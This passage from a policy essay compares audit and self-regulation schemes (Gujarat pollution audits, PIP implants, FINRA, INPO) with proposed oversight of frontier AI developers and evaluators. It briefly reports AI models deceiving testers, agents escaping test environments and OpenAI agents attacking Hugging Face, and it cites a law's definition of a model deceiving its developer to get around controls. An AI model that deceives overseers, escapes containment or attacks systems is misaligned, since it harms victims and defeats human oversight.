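The best evidence on these levers comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the report to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for an inaccurate report, and they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

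In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied an audit system in which factories chose and paid their auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told them that the system produced unreliable information. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. This suggests that many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

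The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
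- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent the same engineers to some of these factories to compare the auditors' reports with what came out of the chimneys and pipes.

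Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. For fine dust from boilers, they reported that 7% of readings were over the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of their dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. A factory that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one with a suspiciously perfect result. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the limit in 29% of readings.

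The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors reported many more violations but were still not completely honest. They put 39% of dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

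Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall difference depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

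The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. It did use them, and in the year before the experiment about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports would have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

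The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show which rule mattered most. They had weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself, because reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began in the second year. They also argued that the rules depended on each other. For instance, without random assignment, an auditor might still want a reputation for leniency to win its next client.

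The experiment did not change who received the audit reports. Auditors already sent them straight to the regulator under the old system, so factories could not suppress a bad result. But factories could choose auditors who would not report one. Taking control of publication away from a company may therefore achieve little if the company still selects and pays its auditors.

The system would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by putting the same instrument in the same chimney. An AI regulator could check an evaluation in a similar way, by asking a second team to run the same hacking tests on the same model. But an auditor who concludes that a developer's internal controls are adequate has made a judgement, and a second auditor who disagrees might just have a different opinion. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore work better for evaluators than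 for auditors.

Gujarat's audit firms were also small businesses with little public reputation to lose. A large, well-known auditor might be more careful, but research on credit rating agencies, which Duflo and colleagues cite, suggests that reputation is not enough to prevent bias. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. This is worrying for AI because, with only about five frontier developers, an auditor that works for two of them could lose half its income by annoying one.

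### A certificate for breast implants

An auditor can also fail because the company hides the evidence. In the EU, a private certifier called a notified body approves higher-risk medical devices for sale, and the manufacturer chooses and pays it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants with a certificate from the German company TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP secretly filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Around 300,000 women, possibly more, received PIP implants.

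TÜV Rheinland visited the implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or inspect the business records that might have shown what silicone PIP was buying. After receiving reports of ruptured implants, French health inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and discovered the fraud. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

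TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. But the deception lasted so long partly because PIP knew when the certifier was coming. The fact that PIP chose and paid its certifier may also have contributed, since a certifier that searched its customers' invoices might have lost them to one that did not. The case does not show how much each factor mattered.

Courts struggled to decide how much to blame the certifier. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers, known as notified bodies, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires certifiers to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years.

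PIP's customers had relied on a certificate, which is closer to an approval than to an audit. No current American law treats an AI auditor's report as permission to release a model, but customers and courts could still take a clean report as a sign that the model is safe. The developer would then benefit from the auditor's reputation even if the auditor had seen very little.

### The terms on which AI evaluators work

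Three of the best-known outside evaluators of frontier models depend on developers in different ways.

METR is a non-profit research organisation in California that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by themselves. It has said that it does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has received free access to models and computing credits. It is therefore much more financially independent than Gujarat's auditors, but it still needs developers' permission to test an unreleased model. In April 2025, it wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model, and that more thorough testing might have found greater abilities.

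METR has also faced limits on what it can publish. When it reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR noted that its other published reports had not required this approval. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, so it had a fair reason to check the report, but lawyers could have done that, and it is harder to see why the communications team needed a veto. Because METR disclosed the terms, readers can discount the report, but they cannot know whether OpenAI changed anything.

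Apollo Research, an organisation founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people using them. When it examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's hidden reasoning and had to rely on summaries from OpenAI. This was a serious limit, because a model's reasoning is one of the best places to look for a plan to deceive. In 2025 Apollo tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice when it released the finished model, and said it had since largely fixed the problem Apollo found. Apollo had no power over the release, and Anthropic decided both whether to publish the advice and whether the fix was good enough.

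Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a security company that tests how well models can attack computer systems. It has venture capital investors and counts leading developers among its clients, so developers can influence it through payment more than they can influence METR. This may not make its private advice less honest, because a developer that wants to know whether criminals could misuse its model has good reason to pay for accurate answers. That incentive is weaker when the developer wants a result to show to customers or regulators, so the same evaluator could be reliable as a consultant and less reliable as a public auditor.

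The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would have better access than any of the organisations in the cases above. The promise does not by itself address who selects them, pays them or approves what they publish.

### Who answers for a test that goes wrong?

Evaluators also take on risk when they run tests, but developers have so far faced most of the consequences of the tests that went wrong in 2026. Plaintiffs sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission sent its questions about escaped agents to OpenAI and Anthropic.

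Developers have a reasonable argument for controlling evaluators' access to their models. Suppose an outside evaluator builds a simulated company network for a hacking test but accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, and the model attacks a real company. Although the evaluator made the mistake, the victim will probably blame the developer, whose name is on the model and who has more money. The developer may then insist on approving every test environment. It might also blame the evaluator in public, and the evaluator would have to decide whether defending itself was worth losing the client.

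Illinois's new frontier AI law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), would do little to resolve this. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours but places no such duty on outside evaluators. Its whistleblower protections cover employees who handle these risks, but do not clearly extend to an evaluator's staff. A non-disclosure agreement could therefore leave an evaluator who saw an escape unsure whether it could tell anyone.

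The definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases the risk of such a catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escaped from a badly built test and broke into a company without hurting anybody would often fit none of these categories.

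### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York required a single audit, but the law firms Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) compared the three state laws and found no audit requirement in New York or California.

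Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later.

The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's results, so a developer may not pay more for a good report. But factories in Gujarat did not need to offer a bonus for favorable reports, because auditors who wanted to be rehired already knew what the factories wanted. The law also does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer. Nor does it define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns most of its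 income from other work for the developer could serve as its auditor.

The US Congress tried to make financial auditors more independent of their clients after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited and put auditors under a supervisory board. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

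Illinois did more about access, giving the auditor a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. These precautions protect trade secrets and dangerous information, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to check a claim against a document she read earlier.

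In Illinois, the developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, and it must explain the redactions as far as it can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can ask to see the report, but their copy may also be redacted. They will get it through the developer, whereas the regulator in Gujarat received the auditor's report directly.

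Auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes following the developer's own framework. A developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. These penalties give audit findings some force, but, as under the Accord, a developer can pass more easily by promising less. If it promises only to test its models appropriately, the auditor has no specific requirement to check.

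While the bill was in the legislature, TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that Illinois would be asking private firms to make highly subjective judgements, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added competence rules, which require auditors to have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. However, many people with this expertise learned it at the companies they would be auditing.

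Not all of the industry opposed the law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that OpenAI endorsed the shared framework of the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach OpenAI called "reverse federalism". The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress, would instead remove Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit takes place.

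### What California offers

California passed two laws about auditors in 2026 without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved both on 9 September.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for this status and procedures for suspending or revoking it. Developers do not have to use these organisations, but those that do may pay them directly, at reasonable market rates that do not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The organisations must send the state a yearly report on their methods, management and funding, but the law does not require them to report what they found at any particular company.

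Developers would have one practical reason to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to the state's standards, although the audit does not decide the case. The 2025 draft went much further, letting private organisations certify AI systems and possibly protecting developers of certified models from lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have given paid certifiers a power similar to the one TÜV Rheinland had over PIP. The final version is weaker, but a careless certifier would do much less damage under it.

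AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

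Auditors may not work for a client if they have an interest in its business that would impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the rule would have extended the job ban to 12 months after the audit. Under the final rule, an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to work for the developer as soon as the audit ends. But the longer ban might have led some of the few people who can do this work to refuse to become auditors.

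### Who wants more audits?

Some supporters of California's SB 813 and AB 1405 had something to gain. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, publicly backed AB 1405, according to Werner's *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (2025), published on the company's own website. A registry costs auditors a fee, but it also keeps out unregistered competitors and makes the profession look more respectable. Abbott's theory of professions predicts that professions will seek this kind of control over their work.

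The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits with the financial audits that businesses rely on. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. According to Citizen Portal's report on a hearing, the chamber's representative argued that the bill's registry of AI auditors was premature because no objective standards existed for judging an auditor's quality. The chamber's members would rather avoid the expense of audits, but the criticism is fair. Accountants worked out many of their standards over decades, while the registry could open before AI auditors agree on what an audit should include.

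*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes such standards. It describes an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's conduct, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. A yearly reading of documents under SB 315 would probably rank near the bottom, and TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP would have fallen far short of the top.

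The levels would show how thorough an audit was, whereas "independently audited" can describe anything from two days of interviews to a year of watching live logs. They would also create work for some of the people who proposed them. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Fathom, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Compulsory audits at the higher levels would bring customers to the companies and influence to the research organisations. Other authors work at universities, which have less to gain, and the paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

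Auditors have an interest in selling audits, which is a reason to look closely at the rules they support. They can be expected to favour a requirement that developers buy audits. Their support for rules that burden auditors, such as surprise re-checks of their work or a ban on selling other services to the same client, would be more informative.

### What the developer still controls

The table sets the American laws and the White House Accord beside the two versions of Gujarat's system.

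| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory, any price | Visits by appointment | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund, flat fee, later a bonus for accuracy | Visits by appointment, plus surprise re-checks | Auditor reports to the regulator |
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Developer decides | No duty to publish |
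| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developer, if it wants an audit at all | Developer; under SB 813 the fee cannot depend on the result | Left to the developer and auditor | No duty under SB 813 to publish findings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Developer, but the fee cannot depend on the result | Auditor has a legal right; developer sets security rules | Developer, with redactions, within 30 days |

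Illinois has limited developers' control over access and publication. California has set some conditions on who can be an auditor. Neither state has taken over the selection or payment of auditors, although the Gujarat experiment changed both, with large effects.

Illinois already has most of what it would need to hire auditors for AI developers itself. The state requires large frontier developers to pay their share of the cost of administering its frontier AI law. It could add audit fees to the same bill, choose an auditor for each developer and pay the auditors from those fees. In a hypothetical case where five developers each paid $2 million a year, the state could spend $9 million on audits and $1 million to have a second team repeat part of the work. Even a much larger bill would be small for companies of this size.

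Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could do the work. If only three firms are competent to audit a frontier developer, and one of them already advises that developer, the state has two to choose from. Developers could also object that they had no say over who saw their most valuable secrets. A state could answer this objection by letting each developer reject one auditor for a stated reason, as lawyers in some courts can reject a juror.

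Public funding would also need a source. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports that, at an earlier stage of the bill, the Government Operations Agency estimated that administering the auditor scheme alone would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is about as much as the federal government gives CAISSI to test models. Fees from developers can cover such costs, but the state must then avoid becoming dependent on its largest payers, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did with Washington Mutual.

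## Would an industry-run regulator for AI work?

In the Gujarat experiment, factories no longer chose their own auditors, who were paid from a central fund. An industry can set up a similar arrangement through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under a government agency's supervision. No firm chooses its own inspector, but the firms jointly fund the SRO that employs the inspectors and usually help to run it.

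### How brokers regulate themselves

The model for the AI proposals is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that oversees more than 3,200 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises it. Every broker that trades securities for the public must join FINRA, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's (Mark Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

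If FINRA wants brokers to keep their text messages with clients for longer, its staff draft a rule and send it to the SEC, which invites public comment and approves or rejects it, often within a few months. A minor change can take effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, but the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. If an examiner later finds that a broker has deleted its messages, FINRA can impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent ban. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

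Brokers had much more freedom at first. Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, according to an article for the Cato Institute. William Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. In 1975, after the industry's own policing proved inadequate, Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions. It did not require most brokers to join a private regulator until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

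Even under this supervision, FINRA's predecessor failed to stop serious misconduct by its own members. Share prices in the early 1990s moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz used public price data to show that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the predecessor ran, almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares. A dealer who quotes only in quarters keeps a gap of at least 25 cents between the buying and selling price, instead of 12.5 cents, and the investor pays the difference. The SEC censured the organisation in 1996 and made it give outsiders more say.

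FINRA also differs from the body that AI companies want. It mostly checks how brokers behave and rarely vets an investment before sale, as Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* points out, whereas an AI body would test products before release. FINRA also enforces laws that Congress passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA works only because the SEC and nearly a century of securities law back it. Even with that backing, Better Markets, a group they cite that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately.

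### The proposals of 2026

Thomas published his proposal in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board.

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), the proposed body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, write the tests, and work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to run them. Developers would share a model up to 30 days before release and work with the body to resolve any problems. Participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Demis Hassabis wanted the body running "before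 year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reported that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks.

Days later, Bloomberg reported on a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). AI companies and Wall Street firms would set safety standards together. The plan did not settle which tests the regulator would run, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

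The table compares these two plans with the fuller design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), published at the end of July. "Nobody named" means that the published outline does not assign the function to anyone.

| Function | Hassabis's body | Treasury plan | Thomas's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | The body | AI and finance companies set standards jointly | The supervising agency decides which developers are covered; the body writes the safety rules |
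| Evaluation | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | The body, by methods not yet chosen | The body |
| Monitoring | Nobody named | Nobody named | The body's examiners |
| Audit | Outside auditors, as part of testing | Nobody named | The body's examiners |
| Approval | The developer, while review is voluntary | Undecided | The body, since a model must pass its tests |
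| Incident investigation | Nobody named | Nobody named | The body's examiners, for breaches of its rules |
| Enforcement | Nobody named | Undecided | The body for light penalties; the agency for suspensions and large fines |

The first two plans would give industry a formal share in setting thresholds, and they include little about the functions that would cause developers the most trouble. That gap may only reflect how early the plans were. But developers would gain a good deal from Hassabis's first stage alone. A shared testing body would give them predictable rules after the Commerce Department's sudden action against Anthropic in June, and each developer would still decide when to release its models.

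Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised Hassabis's plan, but Mark Zuckerberg did not. Officials presented the framework to Trump and several developers in mid-August, and the following week Zuckerberg told Trump that he opposed it, according to the White House official whom Mint cites. Another person said Zuckerberg had asked only that Trump appoint people who shared his light-touch views. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 4 September the White House was weighing a FINRA-style body against voluntary ratings like those the film industry gives its own films.

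In September the White House announced the Accord, which lacks the supervisor, inspectors and compulsory membership of a self-regulatory organization (SRO). On 8 October, however, Daws (2026) wrote in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, might let industry leaders establish an SRO for safety and security standards. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, where he supervised FINRA, the brokerage industry's SRO. He has also said that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and his task force is considering compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

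In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described the SRO as one of several ideas under discussion. Nobody had created one, and Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* in late November that the federal bills that would make testing or audits compulsory had not become law. Hassabis will almost certainly miss his target date. The government's next chance to take up the idea is in February 2027, when Clayton's recommendations are due.

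### Reactor operators as hostages

The strongest evidence that an industry can police itself comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company ran the plant, but the accident turned the public and regulators against every company that owned a reactor. Before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants.

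In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explains why companies accepted INPO's criticism. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, spend days inside a plant and grade it. Each year INPO gathers the chief executives and shows them how their plants compare. An executive with a bad grade therefore sits among people who understand what it means and know that an accident at his plant could close theirs. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

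Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then wrote a severe letter to the owner's directors, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's advice became hard to ignore only after the government had used its own power.

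Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per American reactor in 1980 to about one a year by the mid-1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and placed resident inspectors at the plants. Rees's explanation of how INPO changed behaviour rests on interviews and case histories, which can show how the pressure worked but are a poor way to measure how much of the improvement it caused.

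The utilities also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In the 1980s most were local monopolies, so they could help another company run a safer plant without losing customers. Still, competition does not necessarily ruin such a system. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied the sale of about half of America's reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity, and found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. But INPO had been operating for two decades by the time of the sales, and the companies still sold identical electricity. An AI developer's training methods are worth far more to its rivals than a utility's safety practices were.

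### Chemical companies without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. For more than a decade, the association did not require outside checks of members' compliance or expel companies that ignored the codes.

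Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They estimated how much toxic pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally release, then tracked how far each plant was above or below that figure. Members' plants improved no faster than other companies' plants, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

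Joining was voluntary, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two later studies covering 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but cut its accidents by more than two-thirds.

These results are compatible if members cared most about events that could damage the entire industry. An explosion makes national news and reminds people of Bhopal. A plant that releases slightly too much solvent every day harms its neighbours, but few people hold the rest of the industry responsible. An industry-run AI regulator might similarly work hard to stop agents from breaking into other companies but do much less to correct a developer's optimistic test reports.

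The threat of a law can supply some of the missing pressure. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) set out a theory that firms regulate themselves to pre-empt stricter laws, and compared toxic releases across American states in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of how easily the public could organise for stricter rules. These states may also differ in other ways, such as their mix of industries. If the theory holds for AI, the Democratic gains in November's elections should lead developers to offer more voluntary oversight, at least until they know whether Trump would veto a law.

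### The end of the auditors' club

American accountants regulated themselves under SEC oversight for a quarter of a century, but the system failed. From 1977, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and a Public Oversight Board funded by the profession supervised the reviews. None of the largest firms ever failed a review, and each reviewer knew that a rival would soon review it.

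The profession also controlled the board's funding. In 2000 the SEC asked the board to examine whether auditors were independent of their clients, and the accountants' association refused to pay for the work. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. Within weeks, Deloitte completed its scheduled review of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and reported that Andersen's quality controls gave reasonable assurance of good work.

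Congress ended the arrangement in July 2002 and gave inspection and discipline to a new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants.

### Would AI developers police one another?

Three conditions help explain these outcomes: a public regulator that will act if the private body does not, members who suffer from each other's accidents, and a penalty for expulsion too severe for firms to bear.

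| Body | Public regulator behind it | Harm to other members from one firm's accident | Cost of losing membership | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | NRC, which closed a plant | Severe | High, partly through insurance | Far fewer emergency shutdowns, with stricter public rules at the same time |
| Responsible Care before outside checks | Regulators with no role in the programme | High for accidents, low for routine pollution | Low | Fewer accidents, no faster fall in pollution |
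| Auditors' peer review | SEC, which rarely stepped in | Mixed, since rivals gained Andersen's clients | Low | Congress replaced it |
| FINRA | SEC, which can rewrite its rules | Low | A broker's entire business | Broad coverage, with some serious failures |
| White House Accord | Agencies with improvised powers | Mixed | None | Too early to tell |

The auditors' case shows that a public regulator does little good if it never uses its power. AI has had the opposite problem, since the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June without setting a standard the company could meet. Thomas proposes a more predictable threat, in which the supervising agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write the rule itself if the SRO failed to respond adequately.

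One developer's accident can harm the others if customers and legislators lose trust in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict inspections cost each of five developers 10 a year and reduce its annual chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%. An accident costs the developer responsible 200 and each of the others 100. A developer that accepts inspections alone gains 0.02 × 200 = 4, which is less than the 10 it spends. If all five accept them, each also avoids 4 × 0.02 × 100 = 8 in harm from its rivals' accidents. The total gain of 12 exceeds the cost of inspections, so every developer should vote to require them for all five.

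Now suppose that customers leave the careless developer for its rivals. The rivals' new income offsets most of the damage, so an accident costs each of them 25 instead of 100. Each developer then gains only 4 + 2 = 6 from universal inspections and should vote against them.

Events in 2026 are mixed evidence on whether an industry-run regulator would work. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but six companies signed the Accord, promising to prevent hacking, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into several leading developers, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes. But Anthropic's shutdown in June gave its customers a reason to try a competitor.

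Thomas counts rivalry as an advantage, because every developer wants the others to face scrutiny. Rivals can spot each other's faults, as Amazon's researchers did before the June shutdown. But an SRO that relied on competitors' complaints would need its own testers to check whether a complaint identified a real danger or was only meant to hurt a rival.

Developers outside the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would also weaken it. The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in the same week as Hassabis's essay, and an accident with a foreign model could damage trust in American ones. Thomas proposes barring cloud companies from offering a foreign model until the SRO has certified it, and having the supervising agency keep a register of tested open-weight models. He concedes that a determined user could still get around these rules.

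### A very small club

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety practices, is the closest existing equivalent to a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI. According to Thomas, who wants Congress to make the Forum the official SRO, every major American developer except xAI has joined. The Forum currently resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, more than INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulator, because members can leave whenever they like and no agency supervises it.

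An AI SRO might have a dozen members, while FINRA has thousands. If six developers paid equal shares of its budget, each would provide about 17%, more than Washington Mutual's share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's budget. Thomas would reduce this dependence by charging companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. But the largest sellers include Google, which builds frontier models itself, and Amazon and Microsoft, which have invested heavily in developers, so the levy would spread the SRO's costs among more companies without spreading influence as widely.

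Thomas replies that a small membership is also easier to watch. Bernie Madoff could hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers, but the public, the press and the supervising agency can all watch a dozen AI companies. He also thinks that new rules would do little to shut out competitors, since a developer that can afford billions of dollars of computing can afford to comply.

Control over who joins the board matters more than how many seats each side holds. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas wants a similar independent majority for AI. Under his design, however, each new independent governor would need the support of most industry governors as well as most independent ones. He intends this to produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let developers reject any candidate they expected to be strict, which is close to what Zuckerberg reportedly asked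 of Trump.

The same concern applies to deciding which developers must join. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who argued for an AI SRO in the Washington Examiner, says members should not control that decision, and Thomas would give it to the supervising agency. In Hassabis's version, the SRO itself would decide which models were frontier models.

A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers offers some evidence of what rules developers might write for themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that it would have let companies pay the evaluators who checked their models, and set such a high bar for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic, which had publicly asked for the government to have the power to block releases, promised to rewrite parts of the bill after the criticism.

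### May rivals agree to slow down?

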